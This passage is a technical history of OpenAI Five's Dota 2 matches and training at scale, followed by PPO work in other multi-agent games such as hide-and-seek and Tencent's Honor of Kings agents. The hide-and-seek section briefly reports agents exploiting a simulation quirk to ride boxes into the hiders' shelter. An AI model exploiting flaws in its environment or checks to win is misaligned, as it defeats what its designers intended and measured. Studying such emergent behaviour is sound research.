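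Visitors to The International played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three ways to beat it. In one, the player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell. OpenAI could have trained the bot against each trick, but it acknowledged that such strange situations would be normal in the five-a-side game and that the agent would have to handle them without preparation.

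### From amateur teams to The International 2018

OpenAI Five first appeared in June 2018, under rules that removed much of the full game. Both teams had to use the same five heroes. The rules banned wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map, and left out Roshan. Inverse argued that the agent had beaten middling to strong teams only because OpenAI had simplified the rules. OpenAI answered in July by adding wards, Roshan and a choice of 18 heroes, changes that many commentators had expected to take another year.

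The matches against strong teams went as follows:

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and ex-professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 |
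| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

The match of 5 August showed how much the result depends on the choice of heroes. OpenAI had added a network output to predict the chance of winning, and computed this prediction for every possible pair of line-ups. A search program then used the predictions to choose heroes. According to OpenAI (2018), the agent had a predicted 95% chance of winning the first game and 76% the second, and it won both. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up for the agent, which lost after its predicted chance of winning fell to 2.9%.

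OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, where a third party provided the line-ups. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. The agent did well in fights but was weak at strategy. Gold also comes from neutral targets and enemy buildings, and the value of a kill depends on the victim. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both human teams seemed to notice this weakness, and they also trapped the bots in situations they could not escape. Mike Cook, a games-AI researcher, thought the bots were very good from moment to moment but bad at large-scale decisions.

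OpenAI did not blame the tournament losses on a late change to the courier rules, and said that the agent needed more training and bug fixes. Before the change, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, and the constant supply of healing items let the agent attack almost without a break. The tournament games allowed only one vulnerable courier per team, and OpenAI Five had trained with it for just six days. The private match against Team Secret two weeks earlier supports OpenAI's explanation, because OpenAI Five lost it 2–1 even though it still had the extra couriers and the teams had drafted their heroes.

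### OG and the public Arena

OpenAI kept training the same agent until it had used eight times as much computation in total as before The International. It then won ten private games in a row against three professional teams. Two of the wins over Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes, so by October the agent no longer needed to win quickly.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five played OG, the winners of The International 2018, in San Francisco. Vazquez (2019), in *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers*, describes the first game as back-and-forth for most of its length. OpenAI Five won that game in 38 minutes and the second in 21, becoming the first AI system to beat the reigning world champions of an esport.

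OG had declined since winning the championship, and Irpan noted that one ranking placed them only 11th. He did not think this mattered much, because the agent had beaten other professional teams and more training would probably have made it better than the best team. OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said after the match that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five and would win very reliably if it could play 50.

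Two games are too few to settle that question, because a team with a 30% chance of winning each game would still lose 2–0 about half the time. The agent's twelve straight wins from October to April are better evidence, since it would win twelve in a row only about 1.4% of the time if its opponents had a 30% chance in each game. The record doesn't settle N0tail's actual point, that people could study the agent and find its flaws, because none of these teams played it more than four times in that period.

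OpenAI tried to find out by opening the agent to the public in the OpenAI Five Arena. From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them and lost 42. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some immediately after heroes were chosen. Without those games, its win rate was still 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117). Berner and colleagues also say that the agent defeated 99.4% of human players, but that figure is the share of games it won. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 (0.9%) beat it at least once.

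This was a much better result than the one-against-one bot's. Irpan had predicted that somebody would find a trick the agent could not handle, and at least one team did beat it more than once, since 29 teams shared 42 wins. Still, the Arena lasted only four days, and most entrants were not professionals. It showed that the agent was hard to beat by improvising, but not that a strong team with weeks to prepare would have failed.

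The public could also play alongside OpenAI Five. It had trained only with copies of itself, yet it could cooperate with human teammates without further training. After one such game, the commentator Sheever said that her computer-controlled teammate had given its life for her.

### How fair was the contest?

The largest restriction was the choice of heroes. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117, and the rules also excluded items that let one player control several units. These limits applied to both teams but affected them unequally, because the agent had trained only in the reduced game, while the professionals had trained for the full one. The small pool also made it possible to evaluate all 4.9 million pairs of line-ups in advance. In the first game against OG, the agent's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. However, good drafting does not explain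 all the agent's wins, since two of its four against SG Esports were mirror matches, in which both teams had the same heroes.

Irpan found the limited hero pool disappointing because it also restricted what people could learn from the agent about the full game. OpenAI had tried to enlarge the pool. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the agent played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level with them before the match with OG. Berner and colleagues were later more optimistic, because early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But they measured this in games that used just five heroes, so the test shows that learning many heroes does little to harm the agent's play with a few, and gives little evidence of how well it would have played the rest.

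Fixed scripts decided which items the agent bought, which abilities it improved and which items it kept ready for use, and they also controlled the courier. OpenAI believes that the agent would eventually have played better without the scripts, but saw no reason to remove them once the agent was winning. The scripts put human knowledge into the system, as did the random variation of purchases during training, which drew on statistics from human games. OpenAI Five used no other human game data.

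OpenAI Five also received the game state as exact numbers, all at once, at every step, whereas a person watches a screen and has to click on units and menus to find some of the information. OpenAI replied that it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. Berner and colleagues do not think this significantly biased the comparison with humans, but they offer no test of that belief, and five players who always know each other's exact health and position have an obvious advantage in a team fight.

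The agent's reaction time drew complaints from the beginning. In June 2018 it averaged about 80 milliseconds. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) noted that this was faster than the human team. OpenAI raised it to 200 milliseconds the following month and saw no change in how the agent played. In the final system, the game continued for four frames while the network chose an action, which gave a delay of 167 to 267 milliseconds, or 217 on average. People take about 250 milliseconds to react in simple laboratory tests and probably longer in a real game. Irpan thought the agent's play against OG looked like that of a person with very good mechanics.

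The exact data and fast reactions surely helped OpenAI Five, but it already had both in August 2018, when it lost to Team Secret, paiN Gaming and the Chinese team. Those advantages therefore cannot explain why it beat every professional team it played from October onward.

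## How the OpenAI Five training run worked, 2018 to 2019

OpenAI Five had trained on about 10,000 years of self-play by The International in August 2018. When it beat OG eight months later, the same training run had reached about 45,000 years, and the later version won 99.9% of games against the earlier one. According to OpenAI, most of the research effort went into reaching and using this scale. Its training system, Rapid, ran PPO on thousands of machines at once.

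### From a game to a new policy

The 2017 version of PPO alternates between playing and learning. A training game of Dota could take up to two hours, so waiting for complete games could have meant waiting that long between policy updates. Rapid, OpenAI's training system, ran playing and learning at the same time on separate machines.

The training games ran on CPUs at about half their normal speed, because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games in parallel. At each timestep, these machines sent the observation from each game to a *forward-pass GPU*, a graphics processor used only to run the policy network. It processed observations in batches of about 60 and returned an action for each.

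After 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of play, the game machine sends this experience, 16 samples of 16 timesteps each, to the *optimiser GPUs* and continues the same game. Each optimiser keeps the samples it receives in an *experience buffer*, which holds 4,096. It repeatedly draws 120 samples at random and computes the PPO gradient on them. All the optimisers then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps their copies of the network identical. With 1,536 optimisers, one update used 1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 timesteps, each covering all five heroes.

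Each update took about two seconds. After every 32 updates, or about once a minute, the optimisers published a new version of the parameters to a central store, and the forward-pass GPUs fetched it. A hero could therefore start attacking a tower under one policy and finish under a newer one.

In this setup, clipping can take effect from the first gradient step on a sample. The optimisers keep updating the policy while the games continue, so the probability ratios have usually moved away from 1 before an optimiser first uses a sample.

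OpenAI did not separate simulation, inference and training at first. In June 2018, it described rollout workers that each ran a copy of the game and the agent. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) argue in *SRL* that separation helps because, when one machine simulates the environment and runs the network, a change in the network's demands can leave its processors idle or overloaded. They built a system with independent machines for simulation, inference and training, and tested it on a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI had used Rapid to solve. Their system found the same solution three times as fast as Rapid when CPUs ran the network, and five times as fast with GPUs. They could not run the two systems side by side because OpenAI never released Rapid.

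OpenAI's robotics team trained a robot hand in simulation with Rapid, the same distributed PPO code used for Dota, and made no changes to it. That project needed 384 machines with 16 CPU cores each. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports that PPO scaled up easily and needed little tuning.

### Settings and scale

Berner and colleagues list the settings both for OpenAI Five and for Rerun, a second agent that they trained from scratch in 2019 to check the first. An arrow marks a planned, gradual change, and a range marks values that went up and down:

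| Setting | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 → 0.001 | 0.01 → 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.00005 | 0.00005 → 0.000005 |
| Horizon | 60 → 840 seconds | 180 → 360 seconds |
| Team spirit | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 0.8 |
| Timesteps per batch | 983,040 to 3,145,728 | 983,040 |
| Optimiser GPUs | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
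| Forward-pass GPUs | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
| CPUs running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |

The first three rows start from values the 2017 paper had already used, but the batch size changed. PPO on Atari computed each gradient from 256 timesteps, and OpenAI Five used roughly 4,000 to 12,000 times as many.

Berner and colleagues do not claim that these settings are the best, since a run of this size is too expensive to repeat with other values. In small runs, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 worked best. Setting it to zero slowed learning, and a larger value did much worse because the agent's actions became too random. The team changed other settings during the main run whenever progress levelled off, and had to undo some of the changes. In the last days before The International, they kept changing the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later called this kind of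 frantic search "designing skyscrapers" and concluded that intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose settings.

By the day of the match against OG, the optimisers had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. The run began on 30 June 2018 and took ten months, but restarts and returns to earlier versions left only 180 days of training. In that time the optimisers made about seven million updates.

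The 770 petaflop/s-days exclude the computation that produced the games. Optimiser GPUs accounted for about 30% of the cost, forward-pass GPUs for another 30%, the CPUs running the games for 30%, and everything else, such as the machines that measured the agent's skill, for 10%. Because a dollar buys different amounts of computation on CPUs and GPUs, dividing 770 by 0.3 would not give the total computation. The figure also omits side experiments and failed attempts. That is normal practice, but Berner and colleagues warn that it makes the number for OpenAI Five especially rough, because a run that continues through repeated design changes has no obvious starting point.

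### How large a batch is useful

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, and many GPUs can share the work of computing it. At some size, though, the gradient is already accurate enough, and further data hardly improves the update. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, written with the OpenAI Dota team, estimate where this happens from a statistic called the *gradient noise scale*:

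$$B_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

G is the true gradient, the average over all possible data. The numerator is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters. The ratio is small if most examples would change the network in similar ways, and large if those changes differ so much that their common direction emerges only from averaging a great many of them.

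To see how the noise scale limits the batch, they approximate the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic function and work out the best step size for a noisy gradient. A noisier gradient calls for a smaller step. The expected progress from one update with batch size B is then

$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where ΔL_max is the progress that a perfect gradient would allow. With a noise scale of 1,000, a batch of 100 achieves 9% of the maximum, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. The first tenfold increase therefore makes each update 5.5 times as effective, but the second less than doubles its effect.

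Over a whole training run, this produces a trade-off between the number of updates S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given level of performance:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Very large batches bring the number of updates close to its minimum, S_min, but use more data than necessary, while very small batches bring the number of training examples close to its minimum, E_min, but require more updates. The *critical batch size* is E_min/S_min, and training at that size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. The theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run.

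Measuring the noise scale takes almost no extra computation in a system like Rapid. The expected squared length of a measured gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so noise makes gradients from small batches longer. Each GPU has a small-batch gradient before averaging and a large-batch gradient afterwards, and comparing their lengths gives estimates of both |G|² and tr(Σ).

McCandlish and colleagues checked the prediction by training at many batch sizes, with a separate search for the best learning rate at each:

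| Task | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average | Critical batch size, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 400 to 8,000 |
| ImageNet (image recognition) | 4,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota, five against five | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The noise scale is accurate enough to distinguish an Atari game from Dota, but not to choose a precise batch size. For one-against-one Dota, it was too low by a factor of ten. The training runs needed to measure the critical batch size for the full game were not feasible, so the 8 million is the batch size the Dota team was already using, given as a lower bound. It exceeds the batch sizes that Berner and colleagues report, probably because it counts each hero's observations separately. McCandlish and colleagues suspect that the full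 game has noisier gradients because its situations are more varied. They also expect noise to increase during training, since the true gradient shrinks as the policy improves while the differences between examples remain.

Berner and colleagues then tested batch size on the full game. In this experiment and those on data quality, they varied one factor at a time from a baseline at one eighth of Rerun's scale, with 64 optimiser GPUs and a batch of 122,880 timesteps, and trained each run for about a week. They counted how many parameter versions a run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating and compared that number with the baseline's. Four identical baseline runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, but they ran most variants only once.

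Training with a batch eight times as large, the size used for Rerun, reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Since the larger batch required eight times as many machines of nearly every kind, reaching that rating took about 3.2 times as much machine time. Berner and colleagues had hoped for a speedup proportional to the batch size. They did not retune the learning rate for each size, which may have reduced the speedup from larger batches.

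The early stage of training is probably another reason. In the formula for ΔL(B), a speedup of 2.5 from this eightfold increase in batch size corresponds to a noise scale of about 270,000 timesteps, the same order of magnitude as the early measurement for five-against-five Dota. At a noise scale of 24 million, the same increase would make training seven to eight times as fast. The measured speedup was larger at a skill rating of 175 than at 100, but 175 is far below the final agent's 254, and nobody ran the comparison at that level. Berner and colleagues estimate that even with a speedup of 2.5, Rerun would have taken five months with the smaller batch instead of two.

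### The cost of old and repeated data

An asynchronous system like Rapid always trains on data that is slightly out of date. If version N of the policy produced a sample and the optimisers are now working on version M, the sample's *staleness* is M − N. In an early design, the game machines played whole games with one version before sending any data, so the data was up to several hours and thousands of gradient steps old when it reached the optimisers. Its gradients were often useless or harmful. Sending 256 timesteps at a time reduced staleness to between 0 and 1.

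To measure how much stale data affected training, the researchers made finished data wait in a queue before it went to the optimisers. Data about eight model versions old already slowed learning significantly. Eight versions are only 256 gradient steps, which took a few minutes in a run of many months. The researchers had expected such a short delay to be harmless because their learning rate was small.

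The PPO objective helps explain the damage because it relies on states that the old policy visited, which become less representative as the policy changes. More probability ratios also cross the clipping boundary, and many of those samples no longer contribute a gradient.

The second experiment on data quality tested *sample reuse*, the rate at which the optimisers consume samples divided by the rate at which new ones arrive. The researchers varied it by changing the number of machines that produced games while keeping the optimisers the same. Using each sample two or three times on average could halve the speed of learning. In the most extreme run, with an eighth of the usual game machines and a measured reuse of 6.3, the agent seemed to stall at a TrueSkill below 75, worse than the simple scripted bot.

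The halved speed is measured in parameter versions, however. A run with a reuse of 2 takes about twice as many versions but needs only half as much new experience for each, so it uses about the same total experience and twice as much optimiser time. Using each sample a second time therefore gained almost nothing. This is surprising because PPO had used each timestep ten times in the 2017 robot experiments. However, the runs with more reuse also had fewer games in progress, so their data was less varied as well as more repetitive.

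Doubling the number of game machines lowered sample reuse to 0.57 and gave slightly faster learning than a reuse of 1, although more of the data went unused. The extra data can help because a reuse of 1 is only an average. If the draws from the buffer are independent, about 37% of the samples are never drawn and 26% are drawn more than once, and adding data reduces these repeats. Berner and colleagues considered the gain small relative to the expense of the extra machines, and aimed for a reuse of about 1.

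In a synchronous version of the system, every sample came from the current policy and the optimisers used it at most once. This system learned about as much per policy version as the asynchronous baseline, but the baseline reached a TrueSkill of 150 nearly three times as fast in wall-clock time. Staleness below one version therefore did little harm, while leaving machines idle slowed training considerably. The same trade-off returned when language models began to take on long tasks.

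Training only on fresh data is more practical in a smaller game. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) returned to one-against-one Dota and changed the asynchronous setup so that PPO trained only on data from the current policy and never reused it. They used eight GPU workers, in runs of 14 to 83 billion timesteps.

### Seeing minutes ahead

For Dota it is natural to measure the horizon in seconds of play:

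$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

T is the game time between decisions, which is four frames, or 0.133 seconds. A horizon of 180 seconds covers 1,350 decisions and requires γ = 0.99926. The final horizon of 840 seconds covers 6,300 decisions and requires γ = 0.99984.

The two discount factors differ by less than 0.001, but they weight distant rewards very differently. Under the 180-second horizon, a reward ten minutes away has a weight of 0.04, and a victory 45 minutes away has a weight of 0.0000003. Under the 840-second horizon, the weights are 0.49 and 0.04, so only the longer horizon lets a victory at the end noticeably influence what the agent learns to do in the first minute.

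To test whether PPO could make use of longer horizons, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with five different horizons, from 45 to 720 seconds. They measured how often each version beat the agent they had started from. The win rate rose with the horizon up to 720 seconds, although the last increases helped less. They concluded that the algorithm could assign credit over 6 to 12 minutes.

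That conclusion depends heavily on the critic, because GAE directly covers only a short span of play. With λ = 0.95, the weight on later prediction errors fades over about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 timesteps, or 2.7 seconds. (Berner and colleagues mistakenly write this as 1/λ = 20, but 1/0.95 is about 1.05.) Cutting the experience into stretches of 256 timesteps therefore loses little. But an action whose benefit comes five minutes later gets almost no direct credit for it. The action gets credit if the critic's prediction rises within a few seconds, so the critic must already have learned that the new position is better. The gain from longer horizons is good evidence that the critic had learned to estimate rewards minutes ahead. How long a horizon the agent needed is less clear, since Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with one that never exceeded 360 seconds.

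Hilton and colleagues studied how a task's horizon affects the best size for the network. For a given amount of computation, the best models in their game environments were smaller than the best generative models, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and they suspected that longer horizons were responsible. They tested this on a toy task, labelling handwritten digits, with horizons they could set from 1 to 256 steps. A longer horizon mostly changed the best model size by a constant factor and had little effect on how quickly that size grew with the computation budget. In one-against-one Dota, the best size grew as the budget to the power 0.76, so with ten times the computation, the best network was almost six times as large. They regard the exponents as uncertain, partly because they could not do separate runs for each budget.

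### Surgery: changing the network without losing its skill

Over the ten months, Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, released new versions of the game, and OpenAI kept adding items, actions and observations. In August 2018, OpenAI also doubled the size of the LSTM, the network's memory layer, from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. To avoid restarting training, the usual response to such changes, OpenAI developed a set of methods called *surgery*, which convert a trained network to a new shape while preserving its behaviour. It performed more than twenty successful surgeries, including one that moved the agent to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against OG.

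If only the network's architecture changes, the requirement is exact. The new policy must give every action the same probability as the old one for every possible observation o:

$$\hat\pi(o) = \pi(o)$$

New units with random weights would feed noise into the rest of the network. The agent would suddenly play badly, and the large gradients that followed would destroy what it had learned. Making a new unit's incoming weights random and its outgoing weights zero prevents this.

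Suppose that one layer has two units with outputs y₁ and y₂, from which the next layer computes z = 2y₁ + 3y₂. Surgery adds a third unit:

$$z = 2y_1 + 3y_2 + 0 \cdot y_3$$

The result is the same as before, whatever the value of y₃. But the gradient for the new zero weight is proportional to y₃, which is not zero because the weights into the unit are random. The first update can therefore move the weight away from zero if the unit is useful. If both sets of weights started at zero, y₃ would be zero, no gradient would reach either set, and the unit would never learn.

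OpenAI added new observations in a similar way. When it gave the agent the time until certain neutral creeps would appear, it set the weights from these new inputs to zero, so the policy ignored them at first. The policy then learned to use them.

The trick fails for the LSTM because its outputs return as inputs at the next step. Giving the new units ordinary random weights would disturb the old ones, and giving them zero weights would keep them all identical, since they would receive the same updates. OpenAI therefore used small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably reduce the agent's skill.

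The team needed another method for changes to the game itself. For instance, it wanted the policy, rather than a script, to control *buyback*, in which a player pays gold to bring a dead hero back at once. At first the policy used buyback worse than the script did. When every training game included the change, the agent adapted its whole strategy to a game in which everyone misused buyback, and its skill fell. The team therefore introduced such changes in a small share of games and slowly raised the share to 100%. If the agent's rating dropped, the team went back and tried a slower pace.

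For the first several hours after each operation, the team kept the learning rate at zero because the optimiser's running averages of past gradients no longer fitted the new network. The team also had to convert all the past versions that served as opponents, since any skill they lost would have permanently weakened the opponent pool.

Deciding by hand which weights to keep was laborious. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated the decision in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*. Their method traces which input features each parameter interacts with before and after a change, then compares the results. When they added 12 new features per hero to the network that had played OG, the method carried over 98.68% of the parameters. The faster version of the method took 38 seconds on a laptop-class processor.

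Surgery could add parts to a network, but removing them was difficult. The network went on receiving obsolete observations, fixed at constant values. It also kept 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment with team spirit, although other parameters could have reproduced any effect they had. A team member later discovered by accident that setting them all to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against its unchanged self. Random changes to the same parameters always made the agent worse, and OpenAI never found out why setting them to zero helped.

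### Rerun

After retiring OpenAI Five, the team trained Rerun with the final code, game version and network from the start. This tested whether the result was reproducible and how much efficiency the original run had lost through its long history of surgery. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of the original's computation, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped it.

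Rerun began training on 18 May 2019. The paper gives its end date as 12 June in the main text and 12 July in an appendix. The July date must be correct, because the paper says Rerun took two months, and its schedule includes a learning-rate change that began on day 42, after 12 June.

Rerun benefited from ten months of discoveries about settings, observations and bugs, and it used no computation on changes that failed, so the fivefold saving does not measure how much computation surgery wasted. Rerun's higher skill is stronger evidence that surgery did harm, because OpenAI Five had levelled off below what the same design could achieve when trained from scratch. Berner and colleagues accept this and recommend surgery only while the task is still changing.

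"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" estimates that training would have taken 40 months without surgery, instead of 10. This assumes restarting after each of twenty major changes and training for two months each time. The paper acknowledges that the comparison overstates the time saved, since a team that had to restart every time would have made fewer changes.

Rerun's skill began to fall once the agents started using the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. Progress resumed when the researchers banned it. OpenAI Five had received the item only after team spirit reached 1, when all five heroes shared their rewards equally. The researchers suspect that in Rerun, where sharing was incomplete, the item made each hero's reward so variable that the critic could no longer predict it reliably.

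## PPO in other multi-agent games, 2019 to 2025

The improvement guarantee behind TRPO, which PPO approximates, assumes that the environment stays the same while the policy learns. In a team game, each player's environment includes its teammates, whose policies are also changing. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

Suppose two players each choose a left or a right passage and earn a reward of 1 if they choose different ones. Both currently go left 60% of the time, so they succeed 48% of the time. If either player alone switched to always going right, the success rate would rise to 60%. If both switched, they would always choose the same passage, and the success rate would fall to zero. But if both moved only slightly, to going left 55% of the time, it would rise to 49.5%.

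### Limiting how far a team moves

One remedy is to treat the team as a single player whose action combines all the agents' actions. The probability ratio of the combined action is the product of the individual ratios, and TRPO's argument applies to it unchanged. The common multi-agent versions of PPO instead clip each agent's ratio separately, which lets the team's combined policy change much more. If five agents each make their chosen action 20% more probable, the combined action becomes 2.5 times as probable, and with 27 agents at 10% each, it becomes 13 times as probable.

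Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, derive a bound for separate ratios. For N agents that learn at the same time, the change in any one agent's expected return is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\,\xi\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where U_j is the estimated gain from agent j's update, ξ is the largest possible advantage in absolute size, and α adds up how far all the agents' policies have moved. Since the penalty depends on the total movement, a larger team should use a narrower clipping range.

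The bound limits the damage that simultaneous updates can do but doesn't prove that they help, so the paper's claim that it guarantees steady improvement is too strong. The gains U_j sum to at most 2ξα, and the penalty is Nγ/(1 − γ) times that maximum. With five agents and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 495 times the largest possible gain, however small the step. TRPO's penalty shrinks with the square of the policy change, so the gain can exceed it if the step is small enough, but here the penalty shrinks only in proportion to the maximum gain.

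Experiments still supported the practical advice. Sun and colleagues trained teams on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which each unit has its own policy. In one comparison, a clipping range of 0.1 gave the best returns on all four maps. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, returns soon stopped improving, especially with 10 or 27 agents. With the range fixed at 0.1, the total change in the team's policies grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Clipping the team's combined ratio worked even better, although the same clipping range is a much tighter limit when it applies to the whole team.

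Agents can also update their policies one at a time, so that each can account for the changes made before it. *Order Matters* (2023) develops such a method, with an improvement guarantee for every agent's policy.

### Hide-and-seek

In competitive games, a changing opponent can also be useful because it keeps setting new problems. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around an area with walls, boxes and two ramps. They can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 timesteps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40%.

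After that, the hiders receive +1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but nothing rewards them for touching a box or a ramp. They nevertheless went through six stages:

| Team that adapts | New strategy | Total games played, roughly |
|---|---|---|
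| Both | Running away and chasing | from the start |
| Hiders | Building a shelter from boxes and locking it | 25 million |
| Seekers | Using a ramp to jump into the shelter | 100 million |
| Hiders | Moving the ramps away and locking them | 110 million |
| Seekers | Climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders | Locking every box before building | later |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents can ride a box because a quirk in the simulation lets them push themselves along while holding the box they stand on.

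The algorithm was ordinary PPO running on Rapid, with OpenAI Five's initial clipping range, λ and entropy coefficient. The results depended heavily on batch size and on variety in the environment. Training reached the fourth stage in 34 hours with the standard batch of 64,000 short stretches of play, but never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. Only two stages appeared when the team sizes, objects and starting positions were fixed and there were no walls.

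Each hide-and-seek agent acted on what it could see, but its critic, called a *centralised critic*, received the complete state of the game, including everything behind walls. This gives the agent no unfair help in play, because PPO needs the critic only during training. OpenAI Five's critic instead worked from the same processed observations as the policy.

Suppose a seeker is dragging a ramp toward a shelter, out of the hiders' sight. A critic limited to a hider's view keeps predicting a good result, so training penalizes whatever the hider did just before the sudden loss. A critic that also receives the ramp's position lowers its prediction when the danger arises. In the experiment, agents whose critics had the limited view never got past the third stage with the same amount of computation.

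The agents' skills generalized only weakly. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tests of memory and construction. On three of the tests, these agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch or first trained to explore.

### Honor of Kings and dual-clip PPO

The Chinese company Tencent trained agents for its mobile game Honor of Kings, which is much closer to Dota. Honor of Kings is simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer skills per hero and shorter matches, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). Tencent began with the one-against-one mode. In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ye, Liu and colleagues used 48 GPUs and 18,000 CPU cores to train each hero, and made a change to PPO that they called *dual-clip*.

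The change applies to bad actions that have become much more probable, which PPO leaves unclipped. If the advantage is −2 and the ratio is 10, PPO keeps the ordinary term of −20. That term's gradient is proportional to the ratio, so it is ten times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1, and a few such samples can dominate the gradient of a batch.

With fresh data, such ratios should be rare. In Tencent's system, however, the games came from many machines running different versions of the policy, so a ratio could be large simply because the data was old. Dual-clip PPO therefore adds a floor when the advantage is negative:

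$$\max\left(\min\left(r_t\hat A_t,\ u_t\hat A_t\right),\ c\,\hat A_t\right)$$

Here u_t is the clipped ratio, as before, and c is a constant greater than 1, which Tencent set to 3. In the example, the floor is 3 × (−2) = −6, which is larger than −20, so the objective takes the value −6. This value does not depend on the policy, so the sample contributes no gradient. At a ratio of 2, the ordinary term is −4, which is above the floor, so the sample still lowers the action's probability.

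The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from the samples in which a bad action has gained the most probability. This is often acceptable, because the current policy takes that action more often, so new games will provide samples of it with ratios near 1. The 2019 paper's ablation experiments, which remove or vary one component at a time, did not include dual-clip. Tencent's next paper, *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that dual-clip raised the agent's rating for the same training time and hardware.

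The one-on-one agents won best-of-five matches against five leading professionals, losing only one of the 16 games. They also won 2,096 of 2,100 games at a public event in Shanghai.

For the five-against-five game, the main difficulty was the number of heroes. Going from OpenAI Five's 17 heroes to 40 raises the number of possible pairs of line-ups from 4.9 million to 214 billion, so each agent's teammates and opponents vary far more from game to game. Tencent introduced the variety gradually:

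1. It divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a smaller network on one fixed match-up within each group.
2. It trained a single larger network to imitate the action probabilities and value predictions of these specialists.
3. It continued reinforcement learning on this network with random line-ups.

The whole process took 336 hours. Training on random line-ups from the start, as OpenAI had done, had not converged after 480 hours on the same hardware.

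Tencent also gave the critic information hidden from the policy and split its prediction into five parts, each for a kind of reward, such as collecting gold or destroying towers. Both changes improved the agent's rating. The agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams in early 2020, then 97.7% of 642,047 public matches. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public Arena matches, but anyone could enter the Arena, while Tencent admitted only players at about the game's highest rank. Tencent's public players could also play repeatedly for prizes, so their matches tested whether people could find a reliable trick better than the professional matches did, although they lasted only five days.

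### Cooperative games on one desktop computer

These projects used thousands of processors. Academic researchers with less hardware mostly preferred *off-policy* methods, which store old experience and learn from it many times, because they expected PPO to need too much data. Yu, Velu and colleagues tested this belief in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), using a desktop machine with one GPU for training.

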